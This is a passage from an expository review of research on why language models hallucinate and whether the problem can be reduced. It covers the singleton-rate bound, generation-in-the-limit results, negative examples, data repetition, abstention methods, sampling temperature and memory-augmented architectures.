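The same loss of calibration, with the same calibration chart, can also affect errors differently depending on how the model selects its answers. Suppose that, on every question, a model gives its top option a probability of 70% and each of the other three 10%, and that these probabilities are accurate. After reinforcement learning, it gives the top option 97% and each of the others 1%, although the top option is still right only 70% of the time. If the model draws its answers at random from these probabilities, its error rate falls from 48% to about 32%.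 If it always selects the top option, its error rate is 30% both before and after.

The charts do not show hallucination rates. Kalai and Vempala mention OpenAI's separate finding that hallucination fell more in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied document, than in open-domain ones, where the model relies on what it learned in training. This makes sense, because one can check a summary against its source, but it means the larger improvement came in tasks the theorem does not cover. A direct test would estimate the theorem's Mis and the error rate on arbitrary facts for one model, before and after post-training. Neither paper reports such a test.

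### Generating from true examples alone

Another argument for necessity does not rely on calibration. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an opponent. The opponent secretly picks a language, here any infinite set of strings, from a list that the algorithm knows. The language can stand for all valid statements, and any string outside it counts as a hallucination. The opponent then shows the algorithm the language's strings one at a time and must eventually show every one. After each string, the algorithm outputs one and gets no feedback on whether it is valid. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some point on, it outputs only valid strings that the opponent has not yet shown.

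Suppose the strings are whole numbers and the hidden language is a sequence of equally spaced numbers, which either starts somewhere and runs upwards forever or runs forever in both directions. The opponent shows 12 and 19. The algorithm can safely output 26, 33, 40 and so on, because any such sequence that contains 12 and 19 must also contain those numbers. It can do this without determining whether the spacing is 7 or 1, or whether the sequence has a starting point.

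No algorithm can reliably work out which sequence the opponent chose. The opponent can show 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "every whole number from 0 upwards". The algorithm must eventually guess this, in case it is the answer. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the guess changes to "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the language was the set of all whole numbers, and the algorithm has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin established decades ago that no algorithm can identify a language in this way for most collections of interest.

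Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even without end. Their algorithm works through this numbered list:

- It discards every language that the examples so far contradict.
- Of the rest, it keeps each one that is contained in all the surviving languages before it.
- It generates from the last language it has kept among those considered so far.

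From some point on, the algorithm always keeps the true language, and every language it keeps further down the list is a subset of the true one. It then makes no more errors, but it may generate from a smaller and smaller part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors, when it generates too broadly, to hallucination, and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

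### What negative examples add

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, examine whether any algorithm can avoid this narrowing when the examples are independent random draws from the language. They define validity to mean that, as the training data grow, the chance that the model can generate anything false goes to zero. Breadth means that the chance that it can generate every unseen string of the language goes to one. They prove that if a collection of languages is impossible to identify, no algorithm in a large class can achieve both.

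The number game shows why avoiding hallucination conflicts with breadth. After seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on, a model either includes the negative numbers in what it might generate or leaves them out. Including them means it hallucinates if the true sequence starts at 0, while it lacks breadth if it leaves them out and the true sequence contains all of them. The general proof shows that if a model could generate exactly the valid strings, one could identify the language by comparing each candidate language with what the model can generate.

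For this comparison, a computer must be able to decide whether a given model could ever generate a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for any model that produces text one token at a time with finite computation per token, even if the model can call a code interpreter. They report that later proofs, some their own, removed this requirement for all collections that fail a variant of Angluin's test for identifiability. Allowing the model to miss a finite number of valid strings does not help either if the set of strings it can generate eventually stops changing.

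The conflict disappears if the algorithm also sees strings labelled as invalid. It can then go down the list and choose the first language that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong language ahead of the true one differs from it in at least one string, and the label on that string rules the wrong language out. Without negative labels, nothing would rule out a wrong language that contains all of the true one. Kalavasis and colleagues use this idea, which goes back to Gold, to obtain validity and breadth together for every countable collection. They infer that feedback in post-training, which carries negative examples, "can be crucial in reducing hallucinations".

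*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if a detector learns from true text alone, flagging a model's errors is as hard as identifying the language. Suppose a model generates every integer, while a detector watches the opponent's examples. If the language contains only the integers from −5 up, the detector must eventually report a hallucination. The opponent can wait for that report, show −6, wait for the next report, show −7, and continue forever. The language then contains every integer, so the model was right all along and the reports were wrong. With negative examples, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages.

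These results give little information about how many negative examples an algorithm needs. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) addresses this question. In its setting, the algorithm receives random valid examples and can also ask an oracle, such as a human judge, whether particular strings are clearly invalid. It must fit the valid examples as well as possible while almost never generating anything the oracle would reject. Nonsense arises here because no model in the available class matches the true distribution, rather than because facts are missing.

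The algorithm often needs exponentially many queries if the final model has to belong to the original class, but a polynomial number is enough if it may lie outside the class. This might be like the difference between adjusting a fixed architecture and adding a filter to it, which would suggest that feedback is much more useful to a developer who can add a filter. Kalai and colleagues note that the method of Hanneke and colleagues needs a reasonable amount of data but is not computationally efficient.

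### How much breadth is enough

The case for negative examples also depends on a strict definition of breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, measure breadth as the share of the language that the algorithm eventually outputs, counted along a fixed ordering of all strings. They cite a result by Kleinberg and Wei that, without negative examples, an algorithm can cover half of any language from a countable collection while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may present the other strings before the algorithm outputs them. Half might be enough for open-ended writing, but someone who asks a particular question may need a statement from the missing half.

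Panigrahi and colleagues then allow errors to continue for ever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which that is the lowest hallucination rate an algorithm can achieve. They also find a collection for which no algorithm can be sure of generating even one valid string, and another for which no algorithm can achieve any breadth, however much it hallucinates. All of these collections are uncountable, meaning that their languages cannot be numbered in a list. The paper therefore does not give a minimum hallucination rate for countable collections, where finitely many errors are enough.

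Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, return to countable collections but add deadlines. They rank strings from most to least plausible and give the algorithm credit for a string only if it appears in time. For some collections, if an algorithm eventually stops hallucinating, the share of the language it produces on time repeatedly falls towards zero, however generous the deadlines. The opponent can cause this by showing strings from a small language for a long time before revealing that the true language is a much larger one containing it. A cautious algorithm stays within the small language and misses the deadlines for the rest.

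If the algorithm may hallucinate at a rate that tends to zero, it can produce half of the language on time, provided that the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. If the deadline is the square of the rank, for example, the thousandth string is due by step one million, and the hallucination rate after *t* steps must shrink more slowly than 1/√*t*. Ganju and colleagues thus find a conflict between speed, breadth and validity, but the hallucination rate required under these deadlines still falls towards zero.

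### From the limit to RLHF

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues shows that, for the collections it covers, no amount of true text will give a model both validity and full breadth, even in the limit. In this respect it is stronger than the bound of Kalai and Vempala, which may weaken as a corpus grows because the singleton rate for a given kind of fact may fall. Labelled falsehoods supply information that true text lacks, so a developer has some reason to expect feedback to help.

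But the theorem does not imply that RLHF will reduce hallucination by any particular amount. An algorithm that succeeds in the limit may make any number of errors first. The exponential rates that Kalavasis and colleagues prove contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how much feedback is needed. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct and that every string eventually receives one. In RLHF, people compare a limited number of answers and may prefer a false one, so developers have to measure how much the feedback reduces hallucination.

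The guarantee for negative examples also does not extend to arbitrary facts, which are the subject of the original bound. If there were infinitely many people and each could have any birthday, there would be uncountably many possible worlds. A label marking 3 March as the wrong birthday for one person would rule out that date for that person and give no information about anyone else. Feedback could train a model to decline such questions, but it could not give the model breadth, because it would not provide the birthdays of people whom nobody had yet mentioned.

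The proofs do not depend on where the negative examples come from or when they are introduced in training. A calculator can label sums, and a compiler can reject invalid code. A developer could also put labelled falsehoods into the pretraining corpus, without needing human raters or a second stage of training.

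## Could better data or pretraining avoid the bound?

The bound is the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration and two other terms, which are usually small for a large corpus. So in practice, a change to the data or to pretraining can lower the bound by reducing the singleton rate or by making the model less calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala expect the singleton rate for published references to be low already. Authors and institutions want publicity, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several competing indexes. Only a very recent paper, perhaps from the last day, is likely to have a single mention. The lower bound on the hallucination rate for references is therefore close to zero, so Kalai and Vempala allow that a change to pretraining might be enough for them.

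This concession removes a statistical obstacle, but it doesn't identify a change that would work. A model could still invent half of its references at a singleton rate of zero, because the theorem gives only a lower bound. If the model invents them because its capacity is limited, the developer may need a larger model or a database more than a better corpus.

### More data

Adding data shrinks the sampling term, which brings the lower bound closer to the singleton rate. It also tends to reduce the singleton rate, but how quickly depends on how unevenly mentions are spread across the facts in the source.

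In a power law, the *i*-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^*k*, for some constant *k*. Under power laws, Kalai and Vempala expect singletons to make up a constant share of distinct entities. The singleton rate is a share of all training items, which behaves differently.

If the list of facts is endless and *k* is above 1, a corpus of *n* items contains most facts with a frequency above 1/*n* and few of the rarer ones, so the number of distinct facts in it grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*k*). A share 1/*k* of these facts appear exactly once, whatever the size of the corpus, so the number of singletons grows at the same rate. Dividing by *n* gives a singleton rate proportional to *n*^(1/*k* − 1). This rate falls as the corpus grows, but very slowly if *k* is close to 1.

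| *k* | Share of distinct facts that appear once | Singleton rate, 1 million items | Singleton rate, 1 billion items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 32% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.07% | 0.002% |

A thousand times as much data cuts the singleton rate by a little under half when *k* is 1.1, and by 97% when *k* is 2. Even when *k* is 2, half of the distinct facts still appear only once.

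If the source never changes, the singleton rate approaches zero as the corpus grows, because every fact has some positive frequency and will eventually appear more than once. But the rate need not fall if the source keeps producing new facts. For example, each year's council minutes record new decisions, so a corpus that grows by adding them could have the same share of singletons at every size. More data therefore helps much more with some kinds of fact than with others. Finding out which kinds would require counting how often independent sources mention facts of each kind.

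### Cleaner data

Correcting errors in the corpus does not change the bound, because the theorem already assumes error-free training data. It can only remove errors beyond the bound, such as the common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that Kalai and colleagues classify as "garbage in, garbage out".

Filtering, by contrast, changes which facts the model learns to imitate. Suppose 20% of the birthday notices in a corpus are singletons, and the developer deletes them all. The singleton rate falls to zero, but the remaining notices are not a random sample of the source, so the formula no longer estimates the missing mass. A model that only repeats the remaining notices never hallucinates when it generates text without a prompt. But its miscalibration relative to the original source is at least about 0.20, because it gives no probability to facts that the original corpus missed or the developer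 deleted. If a user asks for the birthday of somebody in a deleted notice, the model has less information than it would have had without filtering.

### Repeating chosen examples

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* ("monofacts" are singletons), Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately repeated some training examples, although developers usually try to remove duplicates. Repetition adds no new facts, so it leaves the missing mass unchanged and reduces hallucination through miscalibration. A model that trains on a fact ten times as often as the source mentions it will generate that fact too often, which leaves less probability for everything else, including invented facts.

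Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based on the one before. The training data were 10,000 entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model picks the year from the genre alone, so it easily gives a real film the wrong year. To vary the singleton rate, they copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, and then sampled entries from the result.

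As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration rose too. At the upper end, the theorem's inequality can hold only if miscalibration and the smaller terms together account for the other 50 percentage points. These simple models were far from calibrated, so a high singleton rate did not force an equally high hallucination rate.

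Miao and Kearns then held the singleton rate fixed and changed the counts for some entries in a corpus of 5,000. For each of these entries, they added one extra count for every pair of neighbouring items. Doing this for 312 entries, about 6% of the corpus, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was strongest where singletons were common. Doing it for every entry had no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

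Miao and Kearns next experimented with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, older models that had already been pretrained, so the results apply to pretraining only by analogy. The data came from 10,000 invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job title and employer. The training sets built from these had singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The researchers measured how often each model's freely generated biographies contained false details, and how often the model wrongly completed a prompt such as a name followed by "'s birthday is".

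In their main test, on T5-Small with a singleton rate of 27.65%, Miao and Kearns trained normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. The error rate on prompts dipped, then settled at about its level before the change. In a comparison run without repetition, the error rate on prompts kept falling, but hallucination remained higher. Miao and Kearns describe the method as preserving accuracy, which is correct relative to when the repetition began, but continuing ordinary training would have produced a model that completed more prompts correctly.

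The best time to repeat examples was different for the two designs:

| Models | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

T5 has one component that reads the input and another that writes the output, while GPT-2 has a single component that does both. Most current chat models resemble GPT-2, so its 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide to them than T5's 40%. Miao and Kearns hypothesize that the difference comes from how the two designs process context. They also report that repetition reduced hallucination significantly in six of eight configurations. However, the significance test they describe compares miscalibration before and after the repetition,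 so it does not by itself show that hallucination fell.

The researchers considered treating the bound as an equation to estimate how much each point of singleton rate or miscalibration adds to hallucination. They gave this up because the coefficients "fluctuate significantly" with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Their results therefore support the direction of the relationship, but nobody could use them to predict a model's hallucination rate from a count of singletons.

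Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the bound that replaces miscalibration, which depends on the unknown true frequencies, with a divergence measured on the training data. This would make the theorem much easier to apply, but the version as stated has a counterexample. A model that only repeats its training corpus matches the training frequencies exactly, so its divergence is zero. For a large corpus in which half the items appear only once, the formula would give a minimum hallucination rate of almost 50%, yet this model never hallucinates. Anyone using the measure should compute it on text the model has not trained on. In their experiments, Miao and Kearns knew the true frequencies and used the original definition of miscalibration.

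Repetition could also have side effects. A model might bring up the repeated facts too often, which Miao and Kearns compare to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They also warn that too much repetition could lead a model to memorise sums instead of learning to add. They repeated randomly chosen examples. They expect repeating singletons would work better, but did not test this.

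### Abstentions in the corpus

Natural text rarely contains admissions of ignorance where a language model would need them. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if nobody does so in its training data. One possible remedy is to add such admissions to the corpus so that the model learns to imitate them during ordinary pretraining.

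We can use the theorem for questions and abstentions to calculate what this would achieve. Suppose that 80% of questions, weighted by how often people ask them, have an answer in a very large corpus, and 20% do not. For every question, the source gives the correct answer 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. Only answers count towards the singleton rate, so it is about 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. The table compares four models, ignoring the small chance that a guessed birthday is right.

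| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corpus, including its abstention rate | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0 |
| Copies a corpus rewritten to abstain half the time on every question | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Copies the original corpus where it has the answer and otherwise always abstains | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.18 |
| Copies a corpus rewritten to abstain every time on questions whose answers it lacks | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0 against the rewritten corpus, 0.18 against the original |

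The model that copies the original corpus abstains equally often whether or not it has the answer. Rewriting the corpus to abstain more on every question reduces the singleton rate, and with it the share of questions answered wrongly. But the share answered correctly falls in the same proportion, so 20% of the answers the model gives are wrong with either corpus.

To make fewer errors without losing correct answers, the model has to abstain more on questions that the corpus doesn't answer, which is miscalibration in the theorem's sense. Answers to such questions make up 18% of the source, so a model that never gives them has a miscalibration of 0.18, which exactly cancels the singleton rate.

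A developer could build the same behaviour into the corpus by adding abstentions only for questions the corpus doesn't answer. Ordinary pretraining would then produce the model in the last row, which behaves the same as the one above it and is perfectly calibrated to its training data. This would avoid the floor without post-training, because the developer would have made the corpus differ from natural text before training began.

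Deciding where to put the abstentions is the hard part. No corpus can list every person whose birthday it lacks, so the model would have to learn from examples when a name is too obscure for it to know the date. The algorithm that Kalai and colleagues construct avoids this problem because it receives the correct abstention rate for each question. A real model might also fail to retain a birthday in the corpus, and the developer would have to predict that failure before training.

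### A dedicated token for ignorance

*I Don't Know* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't require handwritten abstentions. It adds a new token (a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word) to the model's vocabulary to represent a lack of knowledge. The token has no meaning at first because its internal representation starts out random. The method then changes the pretraining objective so that the model shifts probability to this token when its predictions on the pretraining data are uncertain. For example, if the model would otherwise have wrongly answered a question with "Germany", it should produce the token instead. The aim is to increase precision, the share of the answers the model gives that are right.

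This changes the miscalibration term. The token never occurs in natural text, so a model calibrated to such text would give it zero probability. If a model gives the token a total probability of 20%, its distribution differs from that of natural text by at least that much. The method is no longer pure prediction, although it uses the same kind of data and can be part of pretraining.

Uncertainty about the next word is not the same as ignorance of a fact. A model may be uncertain whether a biography will continue with "She" or "The physicist" even when it would get every fact in the sentence right. It may also assign high probability to a widespread misconception. A training signal based on uncertainty over words could therefore make the model abstain needlessly in the first case and fail to make it abstain in the second.

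### Sampling at low temperature

A developer can also change how the system selects its output, without changing the data or the model, by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the system favours likely outputs. At temperature *T*, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, the system becomes nearly certain to pick the most probable option.

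Lowering the temperature can, in theory, greatly reduce hallucination. In the earlier invented world with a million possible statements, the calibrated model hallucinates 20% of the time and makes each known truth about 5,000 times as likely as any given unseen statement. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole statements raises that ratio to about 25 million and cuts the hallucination rate to about 0.005%. Miscalibration rises from 0 to about 0.20, which again matches the missing mass.

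In practice, systems apply temperature to one token at a time, which can have the opposite effect. In the birthday example, when the model that copies the original corpus lacks a person's birthday, it gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each possible date about 0.25%. If the system compared complete responses and picked the most probable, it would abstain on every such question. It would answer 80% of all questions correctly and none wrongly.

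But suppose that every dated answer begins with "Her birthday is". A system that chooses word by word starts with "Her", which has a probability of 90%, and then has to name a date. It never abstains, and its error rate rises from 18% to 20%. Miscalibration is high either way, at about 0.26 when the system compares complete responses and 0.28 when it chooses word by word. Giving up calibration removes the guaranteed lower bound on errors, but whether the errors go away depends on which responses receive the probability instead.

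### What fewer singletons might cost

Curating a corpus to contain few singletons may also reduce a model's ability to suggest new, true statements. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) apply the bound to scientific discovery in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and nearly all are false, so a model that generates one will almost never make a discovery.

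Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore relax the regularity assumption. They assume a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the frontier statements a model generates, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model produces an average of one hallucination for every discovery.

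They also derive an upper bound on the expected probability of generating a discovery. If the calibration measure never groups frontier statements with statements from the corpus, this probability is at most β times the sum of the singleton rate, the calibration error and a small sampling term. A corresponding lower bound uses α in place of β and subtracts the calibration error. This lower bound also shrinks as more of the model's unseen output falls outside the frontier. So a calibrated model with few singletons in its data should make few discoveries.

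To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. In one task, the models had to propose a material's formula from its chemical elements, desired properties and a description of its crystal structure. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In the other task, the models had to propose an edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. A response counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded answer.

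Discoveries increased with the singleton rate in both tasks and for both models, whether the models gave one answer without random sampling or had 16 attempts at a temperature of 1. Uzunoglu and colleagues also built training sets that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, to check that the cause was not a more varied training set. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same snapshot as its training data, both discoveries and hallucinations became more frequent.

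They also trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples for three or five passes instead of one. Calibration error then increased with the singleton rate, and the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat. The extra passes helped when singletons were rare, but a single pass worked best when they were common. Repetition may therefore reduce a model's ability to make discoveries under some conditions. However, this experiment repeated the whole training set, whereas Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of it.

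These tests use a looser definition of a singleton than the theorem. In the materials task, an example counts as a singleton if no other example has the same combination of elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide would count as two mentions of one item. Materials and DNA sequences also follow patterns that a model can learn, unlike strangers' birthdays. The results are a reason to keep rare examples in scientific data, but they do not suggest that a model could discover arbitrary facts.

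### An earlier departure

More data can avoid the bound where it lowers the singleton rate, because the model can then make fewer errors while staying calibrated to natural text. The other proposals that lower the bound move the model away from that text. Repetition, filtering and targeted abstentions do this through the corpus, a token for ignorance does it through the training objective, and a low temperature does it when the system generates output. These methods still cause miscalibration, but developers can introduce it before or during pretraining. The claim that it has to come after pretraining is therefore false as a matter of logic.

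Post-training could still be necessary in practice. Miao and Kearns, and separately Uzunoglu and colleagues, altered the fine-tuning data of pretrained transformers, so neither set of experiments shows that a change to pretraining could replace post-training in a large model. Post-training also has an advantage for abstention, because the developer can first question the pretrained model to see what it gets wrong. Before pretraining, the developer has to guess which facts the model will fail to learn.

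## Could a different architecture avoid the bound?

Developers could also change the model instead of the corpus. For arbitrary facts, the theorem leaves little room for this to help, because Kalai and Vempala's proof uses only the probabilities that a model gives to statements, regardless of how it computes them. Any two models that gave identical probabilities to statements would hallucinate equally often, even if one were a transformer and the other a lookup table or a design not yet invented.

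Miscalibration is the only term in the bound that depends on the model. The others (the singleton rate, the ratio of facts to falsehoods and the size of the corpus) are the same for every model trained on the same data. A new architecture can therefore get below the minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models only by departing from the distribution of natural text. It may still prevent many errors, since real models make more errors than the theorem makes unavoidable.

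### Missing information and poor models

Kalai and colleagues separate errors caused by missing information from errors caused by a poor model. No architecture can recover a stranger's birthday from a corpus that never mentions it, but a better model could avoid errors of the second kind with the same corpus. A model may be poor because no model in its family can represent the pattern, as when a straight line has to separate the points inside a circle from those outside it. Or the family may be flexible enough, but the particular model fits badly.

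Kalai and colleagues quantify the limits of a model family by returning to the Is-It-Valid task of sorting valid statements from errors. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family can achieve at any probability threshold. The rate at which a model in the family generates errors is at least 2 × opt, minus the model's miscalibration and the ratio of valid responses to errors. Unlike the singleton rate, opt depends on the architecture.

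The trigram model sees only "out of" when it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Any threshold therefore either accepts "her mind" after both the sentence that begins with "She" and the one that begins with "He", or rejects it after both, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. The same is true of "his mind", so opt is 1/2. More training text would not change this.

A model of the same type would need to use the eight preceding words to reach the pronoun. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-word sequences, so no corpus could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A transformer's architecture removes this error because it lets the model use the pronoun directly and apply what it has learned from other sentences.

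Letter counting, where DeepSeek-V3 failed and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, is less clear. V3 usually receives text in pieces of several letters, something like D, EEP, SEE and K for "DEEPSEEK", so its input does not show each letter separately. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in May 2025, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is the better model for the task, assuming that V3 and R1 had similar training data.

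However, DeepSeek made R1 mainly by applying reinforcement learning to the base model behind V3. R1 has the same network but learned in post-training to write out intermediate steps. The example shows that a model can avoid this error without any new facts, but it doesn't show that the remedy has to be architectural. An architectural remedy might be to have the model read individual characters.

There are also questions that no architecture could answer in practice, even though the answer follows from information the model has. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a message that is computationally intractable to decrypt. "I don't know" is a valid response, and a model that guesses will usually be wrong.

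### Generating one token at a time

Some critics blame hallucination on the fact that most language models produce text one token at a time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued in talks that errors compound. Suppose each token has probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, about 37% of 100-token answers are correct, and fewer than 1% of 500-token answers.

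The calculation assumes that every token carries the same independent risk, but in "Her birthday is 3 March", nearly all of the risk is in the date. A model can also notice a mistake and correct it later in the answer. The formula doesn't depend on the order in which tokens are produced, so a system that produced all 500 at once, each with an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, would do equally badly.

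Kalai and Vempala respond to a stronger version of the argument, which they attribute to Zhang and colleagues (2023). In this version, a model writes a plausible opening that it cannot complete truthfully. A model that does not have Adam Kalai's birthday might begin "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have to name a date.

They reply that any probability distribution over documents, including one that never produces a falsehood, can be written as a series of probabilities for the next token. The probability of a document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the ideal response to a birthday question is always "I don't know", a token-by-token model can produce it by giving "I" a probability of 100% as the first word, "don't" 100% as the second, and so on, so it never starts a sentence with "Her birthday is" that it would then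 have to finish.

The training objectives are equivalent too, because the logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Training a model to predict each token is therefore the same, statistically, as training it to predict whole documents. Text diffusion models, which refine many words of a passage together, would face the same floor if they matched the same distribution. (The equivalence applies to sampling from the model's probabilities. As the earlier birthday example showed, picking the likeliest word at each step can give a different answer from picking the likeliest complete response.)

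Kalai and Vempala concede that the equivalence ignores how much computation is required, and that generating one token at a time may therefore cause transformers to hallucinate. They compare the equivalence to the claim that an author could write a book one word at a time, in order and without revising. This is possible in principle, but books generally take many revisions.

If someone asks a model whether 9,409 is prime and why, the model has to factor the number before it can correctly choose "Yes" or "No" as its first word. If it starts with "Yes", it can't go on to give a true explanation, because 9,409 is 97 × 97. A model that works through the problem first, or revises its draft, can avoid the error.

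The token-by-token argument is therefore most convincing as an account of poor models. It applies to questions that a model could answer with more computation. Revision would not supply a birthday that is missing from the training corpus, but it could lead the model to withdraw a guess and abstain.

### Adding memory to the network

A model of limited capacity may also get a fact wrong when the corpus contains it, so Kalai and Vempala support consulting a store of facts during generation. They cite RETRO (Borgeaud et al., 2022), which searches a very large collection of text for passages similar to the one it is processing and feeds them into the network's internal layers. This search is part of the architecture, unlike retrieval in which a developer adds documents to an ordinary model's prompt at answer time.

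Memory layers instead keep the additional information in trainable parameters. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), the network turns its input into a query, compares the query with a very large set of keys, and reads the values attached to the best matches. Each input uses only a few memory slots, so a developer can add a great many with little extra computation. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer at language modelling and ran twice as fast.

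In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues extended this approach to 128 billion memory parameters and pretrained models on a trillion tokens. Their models outperformed conventional ones with more than twice the computing budget, with especially large gains on factual tasks. This fits Kalai and Vempala's suspicion that limited capacity causes some hallucinations.

Neither RETRO nor a memory layer has a built-in way to report that it found nothing, because the search returns the closest matches however poor they are. Developers also can't easily check whether a memory layer is missing a fact, because its values are learned numbers. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a broad group of memory designs, including two lookup-based ones from 2026, can improve factual accuracy, but that nobody can directly inspect or edit their contents. Training a model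 with such a memory only to predict text pushes it, like any other base model, to generate unseen statements at the rate of the missing mass.

### Limited-memory language models

A limited-memory language model keeps specific facts in a readable database and learns during pretraining to look them up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built the first of these models in three steps:

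- GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of documents, and a smaller model trained on the results did the same for a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact became an entry such as "Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769". The database had 54.6 million entries.
- The researchers inserted the matching lookup into the training text just before each fact. They left the looked-up value out of the training loss, so the model had no incentive to memorise it, but they did train the model to write the query and to continue the text once the value was there.
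- At answer time, the model writes a query, a program finds the closest entry, and the model continues with the result in its context.

Feldman and colleagues replaced the written query with a vector taken from the model's internal state, and stored short passages of free text instead of fixed triples. Their Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, and another that also covers general web text has about 2.2 billion.

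Both teams compared their models with ordinary ones of the same size, then tested the new models with lookups disabled. In the biography test, a second system breaks each generated biography into claims and checks them against a trusted source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, and the scores below from Zhao and colleagues also include a penalty for very short biographies. The other scores are the shares of questions or sentences that the model got right. The two teams tested biographies of different people and used different checkers, so their biography scores are not directly comparable.

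| Model and test | Ordinary model | With database | Lookups disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters: biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Same model: completing factual sentences | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters: biographies | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |
| Same model: completing factual sentences | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
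| Same model: questions about rarely viewed subjects | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| Same model: SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |

The database made a large difference to biographies and direct questions, and a smaller one to sentence completion. On biographies, Zhao and colleagues' model came close to the 34.0% scored by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The drop when lookups are disabled suggests that training moved many facts out of the network.

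Of these tests, the biography test comes closest to measuring hallucination. Without the penalty for short biographies, the share of unsupported claims in the test by Zhao and colleagues fell from about 83% to a still high 67%. Both teams used small models and acknowledge that their experiments are limited in scale.

Feldman and colleagues also report that a version trained on web text answered 21.7% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, about the same as GPT-4o mini and more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that it hallucinates less than Sonnet 4.5, because the score counts only correct answers and treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. The benchmark is also meant to measure what models have stored in their parameters, but this model could look up the answers.

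### When the database lacks the fact

These designs do not yet abstain reliably when a lookup fails. In the biography test by Zhao and colleagues, if no entry was similar enough to the query, the program inserted the word "unknown" and let the model continue. They had not trained the model to handle this case and leave that to future work. In their sentence test, the model went back to ordinary generation. Feldman and colleagues also fall back on ordinary generation in all their factual tests, so that the model can still answer when a fact is not in the database. If the fact is arbitrary and the model has not memorised it either, the model has to guess.

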